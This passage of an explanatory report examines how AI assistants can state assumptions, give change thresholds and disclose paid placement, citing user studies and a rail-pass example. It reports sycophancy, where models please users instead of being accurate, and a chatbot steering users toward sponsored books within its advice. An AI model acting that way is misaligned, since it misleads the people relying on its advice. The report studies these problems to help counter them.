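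No display significantly improved people's accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. Shaded words made people agree with the model more often, in 73% of cases, compared with 67% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Step-by-step scores made people check less: they opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, although another passage in the paper gives lower figures for those who saw the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the displays failed to improve accuracy partly because models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

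Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. That result is mildly encouraging for "I'm assuming", which is also in the first person, but nobody has compared that phrase with an impersonal version such as "This answer assumes".

### Counterfactual explanations

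*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a way to explain automated decisions without describing how the program works. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have approved it at £45,000. An applicant who actually earns £50,000 can contest the decision, and one who does earn £30,000 knows what would have to change, without either needing to understand the millions of variables inside the program.

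A change condition, such as "fewer than 50 one-way journeys", works in the same way. The main difference is that the lender has a figure for the applicant's income, while the model has only guessed how often the passenger travels. "If you made 40 journeys a year, I'd have recommended single tickets" shows that the number of journeys matters, but the passenger may think the model has the real figure. The words "I'm assuming" make clear that the model is guessing.

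Evidence on how such explanations affect decisions is mixed. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a program. One group received no explanation, one saw a list of the most important features, one saw a single alternative house that would have changed the prediction, and one saw ranges of values that would have changed it. Only the people who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than those who received no explanation. They also left the estimate to the program more often, which was generally sensible because people tended to make larger errors on their own.

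This gives modest support to stating a threshold instead of a single example, so "fewer than 50 journeys" may work better than "if you made 40 journeys". The support is only modest because the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. Ranges also stopped affecting how often people relied on the program when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. In an incomplete chat request, by contrast, only the user has the missing facts.

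Counterfactual explanations can also be confusing. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used loan applications, people generally understood on-screen information less well when it came with these explanations.

A model may also misstate the threshold at which its recommendation would change. When Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, the models found it only 15% of the time on average. A passenger can't detect such an error by reading the explanation, but can check the rail-pass threshold against the prices.

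### System cards and disclosure of paid placement

A system card helps a company or regulator decide whether a model is suitable for some purpose. Outside evaluators with access to the model can repeat the tests it reports. But few people would read a system card before buying a train ticket, and reading it wouldn't help them much, because even if they learned that the model gives good travel advice 92% of the time, they couldn't tell whether the reply they received was among the other 8%.

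Disclosure of paid placement is more specific. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had extended them to several more countries by August. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to label advertisements, keep them visually separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Users can see the label and the separation, but they can't check the promise about influence, because that would require comparing many answers with and without advertising or inspecting the system itself.

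People may also overlook a disclosure. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment with 179 people in which a chatbot worked advertising into its replies. About half of the participants who saw replies with a disclosure did not notice any advertisements.

Noticing a label may not be enough either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book from a catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one. When a chatbot actively promoted those books, 61% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

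The label raised people's score for identifying sponsored books from 18% to 35%, but recognising a promotion did not make most of them choose differently. The chatbot in this experiment promoted books within its advice, so the result doesn't show what happens when a company keeps advertisements separate, as OpenAI promises to do.

### What a user can and cannot check

The main argument for stating assumptions is that users are the best judges of claims about what they want, but cannot check claims about what happened inside the model.

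A result from Palod and colleagues supports the part about the model. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the full reasoning. But a different model had written the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers, so the explanations people found most informative could not have described how the answers came about.

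The part about the user has less direct support. Callers to the room-booking system corrected most of the mistakes that mattered, but participants in the smart-lock experiment missed most of the mistakes they were shown. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also watched 15 people use ChatGPT, all of whom regularly analysed data. Of the 301 messages they wrote, 36 corrected an assumption the model made. This shows that experienced users do make corrections, but not how many wrong assumptions they missed.

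A stated assumption also implies that the recommendation depends on it. If the reply is "I'm assuming you commute, so I recommend the pass," the passenger can confirm that they commute but can't tell from that one reply whether the model would have recommended something else if they didn't. Suppose the railway had paid for the recommendation and the model would have suggested the pass to anyone. A commuter would agree with the assumption without learning the real reason for the advice. Developers can look for such cases with the faithfulness test, in which they change the assumed fact and rerun the request.

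A correct threshold can protect the user even when the statement containing it is unfaithful. Single tickets are cheaper below 50 journeys whatever caused the model to recommend the pass, so an occasional traveller can still see that the pass doesn't suit them. This is a stronger reason to state a change condition than the hope that models will describe themselves accurately.

Users can judge an assumption only if they understand it and know enough about the facts. A student who asks for help with data from a medical trial may read "I'm assuming the missing values are missing at random" and have no idea whether that is true or why it matters. "I'm assuming that patients who dropped out were no sicker than those who stayed" is easier to understand. The student may still not know whether it is true, but can ask whoever ran the trial. If nobody is likely to know, the model should also run the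 analysis assuming that the patients who dropped out were sicker, and show how much the result changes.

People may also be poor judges of assumptions that don't flatter them. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) examines the assumptions models report when people ask for advice. According to the summary in *Social Priors* (2026), "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in these reports, appearing in 12% to 16% of them. The reported assumptions predicted how sycophantic a reply would be, meaning how much it would please or agree with the user instead of being accurate. When the researchers altered the model's internal representation of the assumptions, its sycophancy changed too, so the assumptions were not just explanations produced afterwards.

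*Social Priors* found the same kind of link in an ordinary model, with a moderate correlation of 0.31, and in three of four altered versions, but not in the fourth. Developers therefore can't assume that every model's reported assumptions are informative.

Someone who wants praise for a business plan would probably reject "I'm assuming you want reassurance", even if it were true. The model can describe the reply instead: "I've concentrated on the plan's strengths. I can also go through its weaknesses, which I'd suggest doing before you put money into it." The user then learns what the reply leaves out without having to admit to wanting reassurance.

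### When the user adopts the assumption

A stated assumption can also change what the user wants, because people often form preferences when asked about them. A user who reads "I'm assuming you want to spend as little as possible" may decide that a sensible person would want this, and come to want it too.

This would be hard to see in a measured correction rate. Suppose 100 people like Ben read that sentence. Fifty object, 20 overlook it, and 30 come to agree with it. The developer sees 50 corrections but can't tell the people who overlooked the sentence from those who changed their minds. Changing one's mind can be reasonable, since Ben may have thought about the $120 for the first time and realised that he needs it for something else. It is a problem if he agreed only because the sentence was there.

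None of the experiments described here measured how often users adopt an assumption. The book experiment comes closest. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. Among people whose chatbot had actively promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. The comparison is limited because the alternative was a dollar rather than a different book, and because the chatbot was trying to sell something rather than stating a guess.

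*DiscoverLLM* (2026) offers more indirect evidence. Of 75 conversations with people whose aims became clearer along the way, only four contained a real reversal of something the user had said they wanted. The users may have had stable preferences, or they may have stuck to whatever they said first. If the second explanation is right, an assumption that a user accepts early could influence the rest of the conversation.

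Researchers could test whether a stated assumption influences people's choices by varying it at random. Among passengers who expect to make 40 journeys, half would read "I'm assuming you'd rather save the $120" and half "I'm assuming you'd rather not have to buy tickets". Both versions would give the price of each option and describe what it involves. If similar shares of the two groups bought the pass, the wording would have had little effect. If most people bought whatever their version suggested, the stated assumption would be creating their preference.

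Facts about the past carry less of this risk, since reading an assumption doesn't change how many journeys someone made last year. Predictions fall in between. A passenger who reads "I'm assuming you'll go to the office most days" may like the idea and buy a pass, then keep up the routine for only two weeks. Asking the passenger to check last year's spending would help.

### Which practices to combine

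Stated assumptions and citations work well together because they expose different mistakes. The passenger can correct a wrong guess about their travel, and the railway's website can correct a wrong price. A short reply has room for both:

> I'm assuming you'll make more than 50 one-way journeys in the next twelve months, so I'd buy the yearly pass. It costs $600, according to the railway's fares page. If you'll make fewer, single tickets at $12 each are cheaper.

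This 40-word reply already includes the condition under which its recommendation would change, so a separate counterfactual explanation would repeat it. "I'm 70% sure" would add nothing if the doubt is about how often the passenger travels. A paragraph on the advantages of passes could do harm, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations weakened the effect of links and left fewer people with questions.

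If the model gives reasons, it should include the best reason against its advice. For the pass, that is the money an occasional traveller would lose, which leads naturally to the change condition. The reasoning can stay behind a button for people who want to check the steps, but the answer itself should include any assumption the advice depends on, because many users will read nothing else.

More explanation is not always better. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites a review which found that language models tend to explain recommendations in a level of detail that can overwhelm users. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant gave people reasons why its advice might be wrong. When it did this only at moments of high trust, people over-relied on it 10% to 23% less at those moments. Giving such reasons every time helped less, and in one version of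 the task people did worse than with none.

Stated assumptions probably also lose their effect if every reply includes one. A paid placement label should still appear every time, even if many people ignore it, because the passenger has no other way to learn that the railway paid for the recommendation.
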